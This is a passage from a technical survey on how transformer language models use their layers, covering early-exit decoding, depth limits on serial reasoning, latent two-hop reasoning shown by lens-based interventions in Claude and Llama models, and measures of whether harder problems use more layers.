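The two Qwen models have different numbers of layers, so the repeated 23 is a coincidence. Song and colleagues state in their abstract that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers. But in their GSM8K results for Llama-3.1-8B, the early and middle layers are the most sensitive, both in the original model and in a version trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

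The final layer is a special case. Men and colleagues found that deleting it from Llama2-7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Deleting only its feed-forward step raised perplexity to 12.4, while deleting only its attention step raised it to just 7.65. They suggest that the last feed-forward step works as part of the output step, which would make it essential for any text, however simple.

Attention in the final layer can still matter for maths. In Qwen3-8B, Song and colleagues found that removing certain single attention heads from layer 35, the last layer, lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 percentage points. No other position attends to the final layer's output, so these heads can affect later reasoning only through the token the model writes. They might, for example, copy a number from an earlier line of working. A copying mistake would ruin the solution even if earlier layers had already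 worked out what to do.

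## Stopping early when the prediction is ready

Early exit decides separately for each token whether to skip the later layers, while pruning removes the same layers for every token. The system decodes a prediction at a middle layer and, if it looks ready, outputs it without running the remaining layers. Small models trained for early exit have skipped more than half their layers with little loss in quality. On current models without such training, even a rule that had access to the final layer's output saved very little computation.

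For reasoning models, "early exit" often means ending the written reasoning early. *NEAT* (2026) measures success by how much shorter that reasoning becomes, and compares its method with others that end a chain of thought once several intermediate answers agree or one has high confidence. Those methods reduce the number of forward passes without making any single pass shallower.

### The exit rule

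Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, give the standard rule. For each new token:

1. Run the next layer.
2. Apply the output step to the resulting vector, as the logit lens does, to get a probability for every token.
3. Compute a confidence score c between 0 and 1.
4. If c ≥ λ, or if no layers remain, output the most likely token and stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

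They compared three confidence scores on T5, a model with eight layers in the part that generates text: the gap between the two highest probabilities, the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after the latest layer, and the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the current top token would match the final layer's. The probability gap let T5 skip the most layers. Cosine similarity often did worse than running the same fixed number of layers for every token, possibly because a very small shift in the vector can change which token the model picks.

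The threshold λ sets the trade-off between speed and closeness to the full model's output. Schuster and colleagues chose it with a statistical test that guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the text stays within a set average distance of what the full model would write. At a tolerance of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the model used an average of 5.73 layers per token on news summaries and ran 1.41 times as fast as the full model. At a tolerance of 0.25, it used 2.62 layers and ran 2.57 times as fast. The summaries were no easier to write at the higher tolerance, so an average exit layer is hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance.

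### Tokens that leave gaps behind them

Attention works by lookup. At each layer, the model turns every token's vector into a key, which later positions compare themselves with, and a value, which they read. Leaving out normalisation,

k(l) = W_K(l) h(l)

v(l) = W_V(l) h(l)

where each layer has its own matrices W_K and W_V. A token that exits after layer 12 of 32 leaves no keys or values for layers 13 to 32. If a later token runs all 32 layers, its attention steps have nothing to read there.

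*River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) describes four earlier remedies. A system can save the exited token's vector and run the missing layers when another token needs them, but this loses much of the time saved. It can forbid any token from exiting later than the one before it, so that no token needs a layer that an earlier token skipped. It can exclude the exited token from attention in the layers it never reached, which lowers accuracy somewhat. Or it can feed the vector from the exit layer into the key and value matrices of every skipped layer.

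Schuster and colleagues tested this last method with an oracle, a rule that is given the final layer's answer in advance. The model exited at the first layer whose top token matched that answer, so any drop in quality had to come from the copied vectors. T5 used an average of 1.53 of its 8 layers and scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, compared with 38.32 for the full model. When the researchers copied the exit layer's keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02. A later layer can evidently use an earlier layer's vector if it applies its own matrices to that vector.

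### Settled, stable and knowable

When people call a prediction "ready", they may mean that the top token no longer changes, that the whole distribution no longer changes, or that the system can tell this without running the remaining layers. Suppose a 32-layer model is continuing "She painted the door", and its readouts are as follows:

| After layer | "red" | "blue" | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
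| 20 | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| 26 | 46% | 40% | 14% |
| 32 | 90% | 6% | 4% |

If "red" also leads at every layer in between, the top token has settled by layer 20, but the full distribution has not. With all other tokens counted as one, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the layer-20 readout and the final prediction is 0.21 bits. A system that samples tokens according to their probabilities would output "red" 40% of the time if it exited at layer 20 and 90% of the time if it ran to the end.

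The readout at layer 20 also doesn't show whether "red" will stay ahead. "Red" leads by two points, and another sentence with the same readout might end in "blue". A rule that waits for a clear lead would exit after layer 26, even though "red" had been ahead since layer 20.

In real models, too, the top token can settle while the rest of the ranking is still changing. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski et al., 2024) gives an example from GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, in which "toy" settled into first place at layer 44, "ball" into second at layer 45 and "ribbon" into third at layer 46. Higher ranks tended to settle before lower ones across a large sample of news text. But the same tendency appeared, more weakly, in a GPT2-XL with random weights, so it doesn't show that the model selects one word and then works on the next.

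*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the original Llama 7B was writing a Python function. "range" was the top token as early as layer 7, lost its place somewhere between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. A system tracking the top token would have had no sign at layer 15 that it was going to change. Even in hindsight, the stopping point could be either layer 7, the first to match the final token, or about 20 layers later, when the prediction settled. The oracle that used 1.53 layers of T5 counted layers up to the first match.

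A vector contains some information about whether its prediction has settled. Lioubashevski and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from a single GPT2-XL vector, how many of the top ranks were already fixed. It was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. An exit rule can use this information, but it will still misjudge some tokens.

Elhoushi and colleagues avoid having to know in advance when a prediction is ready. Their system drafts several tokens with the early layers, runs the remaining layers over all of them at once, and corrects any that don't match the full model's predictions. Checking tokens in parallel is faster than generating them one by one, and the speed-ups ranged from 1.34 to 2.16 times. These speed-ups don't show that the later layers were unnecessary, because those layers still check every drafted token.

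### What exit training changes

The main early results came from models trained to exit. In *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (2019), Elbayad, Gu and colleagues worked with translation models that write through six layers. They attached an output classifier to each layer and trained all six to predict the next word:

loss = −(1/6) Σ log p_n(correct next word)

where p_n is the prediction after layer n. A second small classifier decided after each layer whether to stop. On German–English translation, one version matched the accuracy of an ordinary six-layer model with an average of 1.42 layers, a saving of 76%. On a much larger English–French dataset, a similar model needed 2.40 layers to match the ordinary one.

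Training of this kind changes the layer at which answers become readable. When every word exited after layer 2, the German–English model scored 35.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, compared with 36.2 after layer 6. By contrast, an ordinary translation model forced to decode at a reduced depth performs far worse than a model trained at that depth, according to *Training Flexible Depth Model by Multi-Task Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2020). Schuster and colleagues had also trained T5 to predict from every layer, so its figure of 1.53 layers doesn't show the depth at which an ordinary model has its answer.

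Elhoushi and colleagues applied exit training to Llama models. They trained every layer's readout to predict the next token and randomly skipped layers during training, later ones more often. They did this because ordinary training doesn't encourage a model to finish early. In the Python example, tokens needed an average of 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect exit rule could have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a loop, which looks easy to predict, needed all 32.

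The trained models lose some accuracy when they exit early. *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tested a LayerSkip version of Llama-2-13B that could exit after layer 15 of 40. When about half the tokens exited early, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 26.4% to 21.6%.

They also tried a rule for processing many requests at once, in which all the current tokens exit if most of them are ready. On GSM8K, this rule forced out 17% of all tokens when they would otherwise have continued, and accuracy fell to 3.2%. Some of the drop comes from the poor keys and values that these tokens leave for later ones. Even so, the result suggests that the per-token exit rule was right to keep processing them.

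### Early exit on current models

The most direct test on recent models is by Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*. Their oracle knew how similar each layer's token scores were to the final layer's, and exited once the similarity passed a threshold. They set the threshold to skip as many layers as possible while losing no more than 5 points of accuracy. These are the results on 100 GSM8K problems:

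| Model | Accuracy with all layers | Accuracy with exits | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 21% | 17% | 2.13% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85% | 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 51% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61% | 57% | 4.48% |

For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, 0.62% is about a fifth of a layer per token. The largest saving in the study was 7.26%, for GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU.

Wei and colleagues call this an upper bound, but it applies only to their kind of rule. Their rule requires all the token scores to match, which is closer to a test of whether the distribution has settled than of whether the top token has. A rule that requires only the top token to match can save more, at least with trained exits. Shen and Zou fitted Llama 3.2 1B with pretrained exit layers and found that exiting at the first layer to match the final token would, in theory, make it 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K, with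 a 6% drop in accuracy. Wei and colleagues also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which is short for reasoning models.

Their other comparisons suggest that training tends to make answers readable at later layers. Early in training, the similarity of Pythia 12B's layers to its final layer rose almost steadily with depth. By the end, it stayed low through the middle layers and rose in the late ones. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B also converged at later layers than the base version. Larger models were usually better suited to early exit. Wei and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models suit it less than dense ones, but GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model, had the best suitability score of the six models in their oracle test.

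Reasoning models also converge late. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) applied the logit lens to Qwen 2.5 models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The overlap between a layer's top five tokens and the final top five first passed 30% between 86% and 97% of the way through the layers. Both this study and the oracle test decoded middle layers with the model's own output step, which can miss a prediction that those layers store in different coordinates. They are therefore good evidence of when an exit system without a trained decoder could use the prediction, but weak evidence of when the model has formed it.

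In two other results from 2026, tokens skipped less computation than the much better early-exit figures suggest. Shen and Zou report that on GSM8K, tokens in Llama 3.1 8B left the original layers after an average of 2.96 of 32. The model ran 1.78 times as fast, and accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%. But the exited tokens still went through copies of all the remaining layers, stored at 4-bit precision, which also filled in the missing keys and values. The result shows that those layers tolerate lower precision, but it doesn't show whether any prediction was ready at layer 3.

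*TIDE* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) reports that 98–99% of the tokens DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B generated while solving an algebra word problem exited early. All these exits were at a checkpoint labelled 31, in a model with 32 layers. The paper calls this the penultimate checkpoint, but its algorithm appears to number layers from 0 and to read the output of layer 31, which would be the final layer. The system also runs every layer before choosing an exit. In a separate test on prompts, 16 of 322 tokens exited at layer 11, and the rest at layer 31.

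### Which tokens exit late

A late exit is better evidence of uncertainty about the next word than of difficult reasoning. A system that exits on a confidence threshold is designed to run more layers when it is uncertain. Elbayad and colleagues found the same pattern even with a trained exit classifier. In two of the three English–French models they examined, words that exited at layer 2 or earlier mostly had probabilities above 80%. Words that exited at layer 4 or later mostly had probabilities below 50%, so the extra layers had evidently not made the model sure of them.

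Some of the words that exited late involved a choice of wording. In translating "Chirac, the Prime Minister, was there", the model used more layers on "présent", though the plainer "était là" would also have been correct. In another sentence it used more layers on "les", because French needs an article before "passengers" where the English had none. Full stops and end-of-text markers exited early, and words near the start of a sentence tended to exit later than words near the end. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues likewise found that nouns and verbs became readable later than function words.

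Average exit layers don't reliably follow task difficulty either. With a stricter threshold in Shen and Zou's system, GSM8K tokens passed through an average of 26.98 of Llama 3.1 8B's original layers before exiting, up from 2.96. At the same threshold, tokens on MATH, a set of competition problems, exited after an average of 13.10. The full model solves 78.2% of GSM8K problems and only 27.0% of MATH problems, so tokens exited earlier on the harder set.

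## Reasoning steps that need several layers in order

A model can complete some chains of reasoning in one forward pass only if it has enough layers to run the steps in order. In Anthropic's Claude models, researchers have found intermediate results that appear at successive layers and help determine the answer. Researchers who tested Llama models on similar questions found no sign that later steps use later layers, but the findings differ partly because the tests measure different things.

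### Why the number of layers sets a limit

Suppose a model reads a list of moves that rearrange five cups on a table and has to output where each cup ends up. Each move acts on the arrangement left by the one before. But each layer updates every token's vector at once, using what the layers below have computed. A longer list adds more vectors to update in parallel, while the number of layers stays the same. A model with 32 layers that handled one move per layer would therefore fail at the 33rd move.

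Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) discuss this limit formally in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Under standard but unproved conjectures, this rules out tracking the cups through arbitrarily long lists, as well as graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. Solving these problems with extra width instead of extra layers would require the width to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the input.

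But a model doesn't have to spend a layer on every move. Two moves in a row amount to one combined move, so it can combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on:

8 moves → 4 → 2 → 1

Eight moves take three rounds, and 1,024 moves take only ten. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a slightly idealised transformer can do this for any task that involves tracking which of a fixed set of states something is in. For an input of n symbols, their construction needs

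4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 symbols and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which leave out the rounding.)

For graph connectivity, the construction needs 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers, so 32 layers can handle 128 points and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. It also needs n³ blank tokens as working space. That is about two million for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the 80-layer result has little practical meaning. Even a model whose depth grows with log n probably can't solve some other problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit.

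These proofs show that suitable weights exist. They don't show that training finds those weights, that a model with fewer layers must fail at a given length, or which layers of a real model carry out the steps. An 80-layer model, for example, could track 16 moves in its first 21 layers and use the other 59 for something else.

Chain of thought loosens the limit, because a model that writes down the arrangement after every move can handle a list of any length with the same few layers. This method takes 1,024 written steps for 1,024 moves, while the construction above takes 45 layers in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model of fixed depth still can't get beyond TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only in proportion to log n.

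### Training models of different depths

Csordás and colleagues found that, among 132 open models, those with more layers scored higher on a set of benchmarks, even after allowing for width. But those models also differ in their training data and in many other ways. Experiments that deliberately vary depth are more informative, especially if they keep the number of parameters the same.

Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers on a version of the cups problem. For each depth, they took the best of several training runs and recorded the longest list that the model could follow with at least 95% accuracy. The results fitted the line

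layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so doubling the length of the list took about five more layers, close to the four in the proof. On this line, going from 6 to 24 layers extends the list from 23 moves to about 310. The width was constant, so the deeper models also had more parameters. That is unlikely to explain the result, because widening a six-layer model from 128 to 1,024, which adds parameters even faster, extended the fitted length only from about 9 moves to 30.

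In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) held the total parameter count fixed at 41, 134 or 374 million by narrowing the feed-forward steps as they added layers. They trained the models on web text, then fine-tuned them on tasks that require combining familiar pieces in new ways. For example, a model might have to interpret a sentence with "hedgehog" as the object after seeing the word only as a subject during fine-tuning.

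Deeper models did better, even when compared at points in training where they predicted text equally well. On three of the four tasks, however, the improvement levelled off between two and six layers. Even deep models in the largest class failed on new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in the training examples, where one might expect extra steps to help most. Csordás and colleagues overstate the result when they cite this paper as finding that depth doesn't help with such tasks.

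In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that depth had a larger effect on maths problems. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on synthetic word problems. A problem might ask how many backpacks a school has, which depends on the number of backpacks in each film studio, which depends on the number of daypacks there. The models came in two sizes, the larger with about twice as many parameters, and parameter counts were similar within each size. The table gives average accuracy over all the tests, many of which used longer problems than any in training.

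| Layers | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.2% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| 12 | 91.9% | 92.1% |
| 16 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 94.0% | 94.7% |

Most of the gain came between 4 and 8 layers, but the gap between shallow and deep models was much wider on the hardest problems. On problems with 32 operations and the question at the end, the larger 4-layer model got 27.3% right, while the smaller 20-layer model, with about half as many parameters, got 87.4%.

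These models needed depth even though they wrote out their solutions. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the training solutions, which included only the quantities needed for the answer, so a model had to work out which quantities those were before it wrote the first line. In a 20-layer model, probes of the early layers were good at identifying needed quantities one step away from the question. Probes of deeper layers could also identify quantities several steps further back, as the serial-step claim predicts.

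When a model's solution included an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually marked that quantity as needed, which links the probe results to the models' behaviour. Ye and colleagues caution that models would need less depth if the training solutions spelled out this planning, and that a single layer might be able to carry out more than one step.

A model with more layers won't necessarily use them for longer chains of reasoning. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors inside Qwen 2.5 14B from those inside the much shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads much the same computation over more, smaller steps. But they tested only one pair of models, and a map that gets most of a vector right can still miss a small intermediate result.

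### Two facts in one forward pass

Much of the research on unspoken reasoning steps uses two-hop questions, such as "What is the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo?" A model that answers "krone" straight away may have first identified Norway (the "bridge entity"), or it may associate Oslo directly with krone.

Yang and colleagues studied questions like this in 2024, as did Biran and colleagues. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Biran and colleagues copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, and the models then answered more of the questions correctly. We would expect this if a model sometimes identified Norway too late, with too few layers left to look up its currency.

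A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. Liu and colleagues tested models on MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions with two to four hops. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 59% of the two-hop questions for which it knew both facts, and the older GPT-J-6B answered 44%.

The ability also seems to take a lot of training. A later paper in the same series as the word-problem study, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), tested models on questions about a birth year that didn't name the intermediate person. Most models did little better than guessing. The ability only began to appear in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and even there it mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background. Small models may therefore be poorly suited to studying chains of unspoken steps.

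### Swapping a spider for an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides the most direct evidence that a model can use an unspoken intermediate result. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude models prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then exchanged the lens's direction for "spider" with its direction for "ant":

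c = V⁺h

h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

The two columns of V are the directions for the two words, V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and c holds the vector's coordinates along those directions. σ swaps the two coordinates, so a vector with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The part of the vector perpendicular to both directions stays the same. After this change, the model's top answer went from 8 to 6.

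Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate word, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the "spider" swap were changing the answer directly, because the "spider" direction already contained some of "8", both swaps should work at the same layers. The model was therefore using the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer.

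The failed swaps are harder to interpret. In a related test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked various things about them, such as a country's capital or language. Only 76 of 192 swaps produced the matching answer, and most failures occurred where the original word's direction was already weak. The lens's directions may be too imprecise in those cases, or the model may have reached the answer another way.

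The method also worked beyond factual recall. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 ended the next line with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the lens's coordinates, the line ended with "the morning light" instead. The planned rhyme had affected the word before it, which changed from "coming" to "morning".

### Three results in order

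Two-hop questions have only one intermediate result. To look for a longer chain, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly without writing any steps. They used the lens to find the layer where each number became the top readout. They then changed each number, one layer at a time, to see where the change affected the answer.

They made these changes without the lens. To replace 21 with 30, for instance, they would take the average vector over many prompts where the first sum is 30, subtract the average vector over prompts where it is 21, and add the difference at a single layer. If the later steps use the new number, the answer should become 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. The layer numbers below are percentages of the network's depth.

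| Result | Top of the readout | Where changing it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 17 = 21 | Around layer 71 | Around layer 71 |
| 21 × 2 = 42 | About 8 layers later | Around layer 79 |
| 42 + 7 = 49 | Final layers | Last few layers |

Changing 21 after this point had no effect, presumably because the model had already doubled it. A lens can show a result later than the model computed it, but here each result also affected the answer at about the depth where the lens showed it, so the two methods agree. This supports the serial-step claim for late layers in particular, since all three steps took place in roughly the last third of the network.

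In a further test on Sonnet 4.5, the same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so the swaps probably don't just push a particular number towards the output. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model much more likely to answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Sonnet also had an active direction for "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

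The lens doesn't show the whole calculation. Swapping its directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the model seems to perform the first addition in a form that the lens doesn't detect. The detailed results also cover only one expression, and a model might handle other kinds of problem differently.

### Removing the unspoken words

If a model relies on unspoken intermediate results, removing them should lower its accuracy most when it can't write them down. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words among the model's top ten predictions. In Sonnet 4.5, the strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on the two-hop prompts from almost perfect to almost zero, while scores on MMLU and sentiment classification barely changed.

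The maths results fit the same explanation. On GSM8K, the ablation reduced performance much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

However, the ablation also lowered scores for translation, summaries and factual recall on TriviaQA, so its effect isn't specific to chains of reasoning. The poor two-hop scores show that the model needs this content, but the evidence that it uses the content in a particular order comes from the swaps and the arithmetic.

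### Why Llama seems different

To look for chains of reasoning steps, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector that carried no information about the prompt, then measured how much the model's predictions for the answer changed. They repeated this at every layer to find the depth at which the token stopped affecting those predictions.

In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the 7 isn't needed until the final addition. If a model worked through the steps in order and retrieved each number only when it needed it, erasing the 7 should still do damage at later layers where erasing the 4 no longer does. But when Llama 3.1 8B did basic arithmetic, all the tokens were about equally important until the middle of the network, and later tokens didn't stay important for longer.

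A second method, integrated gradients, gave the same result. It estimates how much a vector contributes to the output by adding up the output's sensitivity to the vector as the vector moves from an uninformative baseline to its actual value. The results for two-hop questions were less clear, but the second half of the network again had little effect. Llama 3.1 70B behaved the same way. Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but apparently the same number for every step.

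The architecture doesn't prevent a model from using later layers for later steps. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, all of them used greater depth for later steps, and the effect was stronger in a design that reuses the same layers several times. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers judged these models by examining four examples by hand. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems changed little beyond the last one or two tokens before the answer.

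Another result seems to contradict a strict order of steps. Liu and colleagues tested when each entity became readable by copying vectors into a placeholder in another prompt and having the model describe their content. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was first readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token. The first bridge entity became readable only at layer 5.6, at the token that names the question's subject. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions.

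They suggest that the model recalls many related facts early on and selects among them later. An early guess doesn't rule out a later chain that confirms or corrects it. The method may also make some answers seem to form earlier than they do, because the model processes the copied vector further before producing any words.

### Models, tasks or measures

The choice of measure probably explains much of the conflict over arithmetic. Erasing a token shows when the rest of the network stops using it, which can be well before the model finishes the calculation. *All for One* (2025) reports that during mental arithmetic, a few middle layers move information from the other tokens to the last token, and that the important computation then happens very late and only at the last token.

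A model that worked this way would have gathered 4, 17, 2 and 7 at the last token by the middle of the network. Its late layers could then add, double and add again in order. Even so, erasing the original numbers after the midpoint would change nothing, which is what Csordás and colleagues saw.

This can't explain their layer-skipping result, in which late layers had little effect on what other late layers added. But an intermediate result may be too small to show up in that measurement. Gurnee and colleagues found directions for bridge entities by averaging vectors over prompts that implied the same entity, without using the lens. They then split each direction into a part that matched the lens's directions and a remainder. The matching part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the expected answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the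 remainder.

The layer-skipping result also depends on the task, since the GSM8K solutions had their steps written out. The written-out steps don't explain the results of the erasure tests, which used questions with direct answers.

The models may also differ. In Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues traced which parts of the network contributed to the answer 49, and found that the connection from the token "7" was strong in the late layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama and didn't find it. Most of the influence in the Sonnet analysis came from parts the researchers couldn't identify with the lens, so it is only tentative evidence of a difference. Scale alone probably doesn't explain any difference, since Llama 3.1 70B gave the same results as the 8-billion-parameter version.

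Running both tests on the same model would help separate these explanations. Researchers could take sums that Llama 3.1 70B can answer in a single token and change each intermediate result one layer at a time, as they did in Opus 4.5. If changes to 21 and then 42 affected the answer at successively later layers, the erasure test would have missed a chain. If the changes had no effect at any layer, Llama probably gets its answers another way.

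## Whether harder problems use more layers

Evidence that ordinary transformers use more layers on harder problems is limited. These models run every layer on every token, so "using" a layer here means that the output depends on what the layer adds. In tests by Csordás and colleagues, Llama and Qwen models relied on much the same layers for easy and hard questions. But Curth and colleagues found that some models reach an answer in fewer layers when the problem takes fewer steps. A model that repeats its layers can run them more times on a hard problem. Such models often gain more from repetition on harder tasks, but there is less evidence that they can identify which problems need it.

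### The depth score

To compare questions of different difficulty, Csordás and colleagues condensed their layer-skipping results into a single number. A layer's importance, e(l), is how much skipping it for earlier tokens changes what later layers contribute at later tokens, averaged over those layers. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

Suppose a four-layer model has importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on easy questions. Then

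d = (1×4 + 2×3 + 3×2 + 4×1) / 10 = 2.0

If the importances on hard questions are 4, 3, 3 and 2, the score rises to 27/12, or 2.25, because more of the total comes from the later layers.

Csordás and colleagues computed the score for the five difficulty levels of MATH and for MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops, using 20 random examples per level. In Llama 3.1 70B, the score didn't increase with difficulty or number of hops. A second version of the score, based on changes in the model's predictions, gave the same result, as did tests on Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen 3 models. The researchers conclude that these models use a fixed amount of computation on a problem, however complex it is.

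The score detects a shift towards later layers but can miss an increase in how many layers matter. Suppose an easy question depends equally on layers 2 and 3 of the four-layer model, which gives a score of 2.5. If a harder question depends equally on layers 1, 2 and 3, the score falls to 2.0. If it depends equally on all four layers, the score is 2.5 again, so a flat score doesn't show that the model used the same layers.

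The score also leaves out a layer's effect on the prediction of the current token, which is where late layers matter most. A model could do extra work in its late layers on a hard token without changing the score. Small differences would also be hard to detect because there are 20 examples per level and importance is based on the largest effects rather than typical ones.

### From a shallow model to a deep one

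If hard problems don't make a large model use later layers, its extra layers must be doing something else. The linear maps that Csordás and colleagues trained from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to Qwen 2.5 14B give some idea of what. The smaller model has 28 layers and the larger one 48. For every pair of layers, a map F predicts the larger model's vector from the smaller model's, with a relative error of

error = ‖h_14B(l) − F h_1.5B(m)‖ / ‖h_14B(l)‖

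The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 24 of the larger model would correspond roughly to layer 14 of the smaller one. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one.

The maps can miss small differences that matter, and they don't compare easy inputs with hard ones. But they do suggest that the same step can take more layers in a deeper model, so comparisons between models should use relative depth rather than layer numbers.

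Curth and colleagues found a similar regularity in their tests with family stories. In every model they tested, the logit lens began to show family words with high probability about two-thirds of the way through the network. The exact point differed between model families but was consistent within each.

### Family stories of different lengths

Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty directly by varying how many relations each family story chains together, from 2 to 10. Each story has one sentence per relation and no distracting details, and the answer is always one of 14 single-token words. They tested GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories of each length.

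At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token's vector and recorded whether the right answer ranked first among all tokens, whether it ranked first among the 14 family words, and the total probability of those 14 words. They chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because they wanted to know how close the vector was to a readable answer, rather than what the remaining layers would probably turn it into.

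In some of the larger models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most of the smaller models, it began to rise at the same layer regardless of story length. The smaller models also answered poorly, so they may have been doing little reasoning at any layer.

A model can reach an answer in an earlier layer without taking fewer reasoning steps. Suppose the right answer needs 6 points to rank first. If each layer adds 2 points on an easy story and 1 point on a hard one, the answer will rank first after three layers on the easy story and six on the hard one. The layers could be doing the same kind of work on both stories, but with weaker evidence on the hard one.

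The final layers can also obscure an answer the model has already computed. On 10-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first up to 50% of the time at middle layers, but only 10% of the time at the output, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because the model was trained to expect a different prompt format.

### When information starts to move

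The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable, but not when the model collects the information behind it. For that, Curth and colleagues used activation patching on stories that contained only brothers and sisters, changing one relation in each, such as "brother" to "uncle". Let D be the score of the model's original answer minus the score of its new answer. The recovery score is

recovery = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

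with negative values set to zero. If D is 4 on the original story, −2 on the changed story and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original preference.

The researchers patched two positions at every layer. Recovery at the changed word is complete in the lowest layer and falls once the information has reached other tokens. Recovery at the last token starts low and rises as the information arrives. In layers where both are low, the information is passing through other tokens or is spread over several of them.

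In longer stories, recovery at the changed word generally dropped at an earlier layer, so information started to spread to other tokens sooner. A model can therefore use more layers on a harder problem by starting earlier. For example, if it starts combining relations at layer 15 for a short story and at layer 10 for a long one, and finishes at layer 25 in both cases, it uses 10 layers for the short story and 15 for the long one, a difference that someone looking only for activity in later layers would miss.

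But in the longer stories, information also began to arrive at the last token at an earlier layer. If the process starts and finishes earlier by the same amount, it doesn't take more layers. In a second experiment with more varied relations, the process again started earlier but the information did not arrive earlier, which fits better with longer chains taking more layers.

The second experiment is also more convincing because a chain of siblings doesn't get much harder as it gets longer, since the answer is still "brother" or "sister". The tests used up to 30 stories per setting, and included only those where changing the relation changed the model's answer. Because the answer didn't have to be right, the tests show how information about a relation reaches the prediction, but not that the model worked out the relationship correctly.

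### What fine-tuning changes

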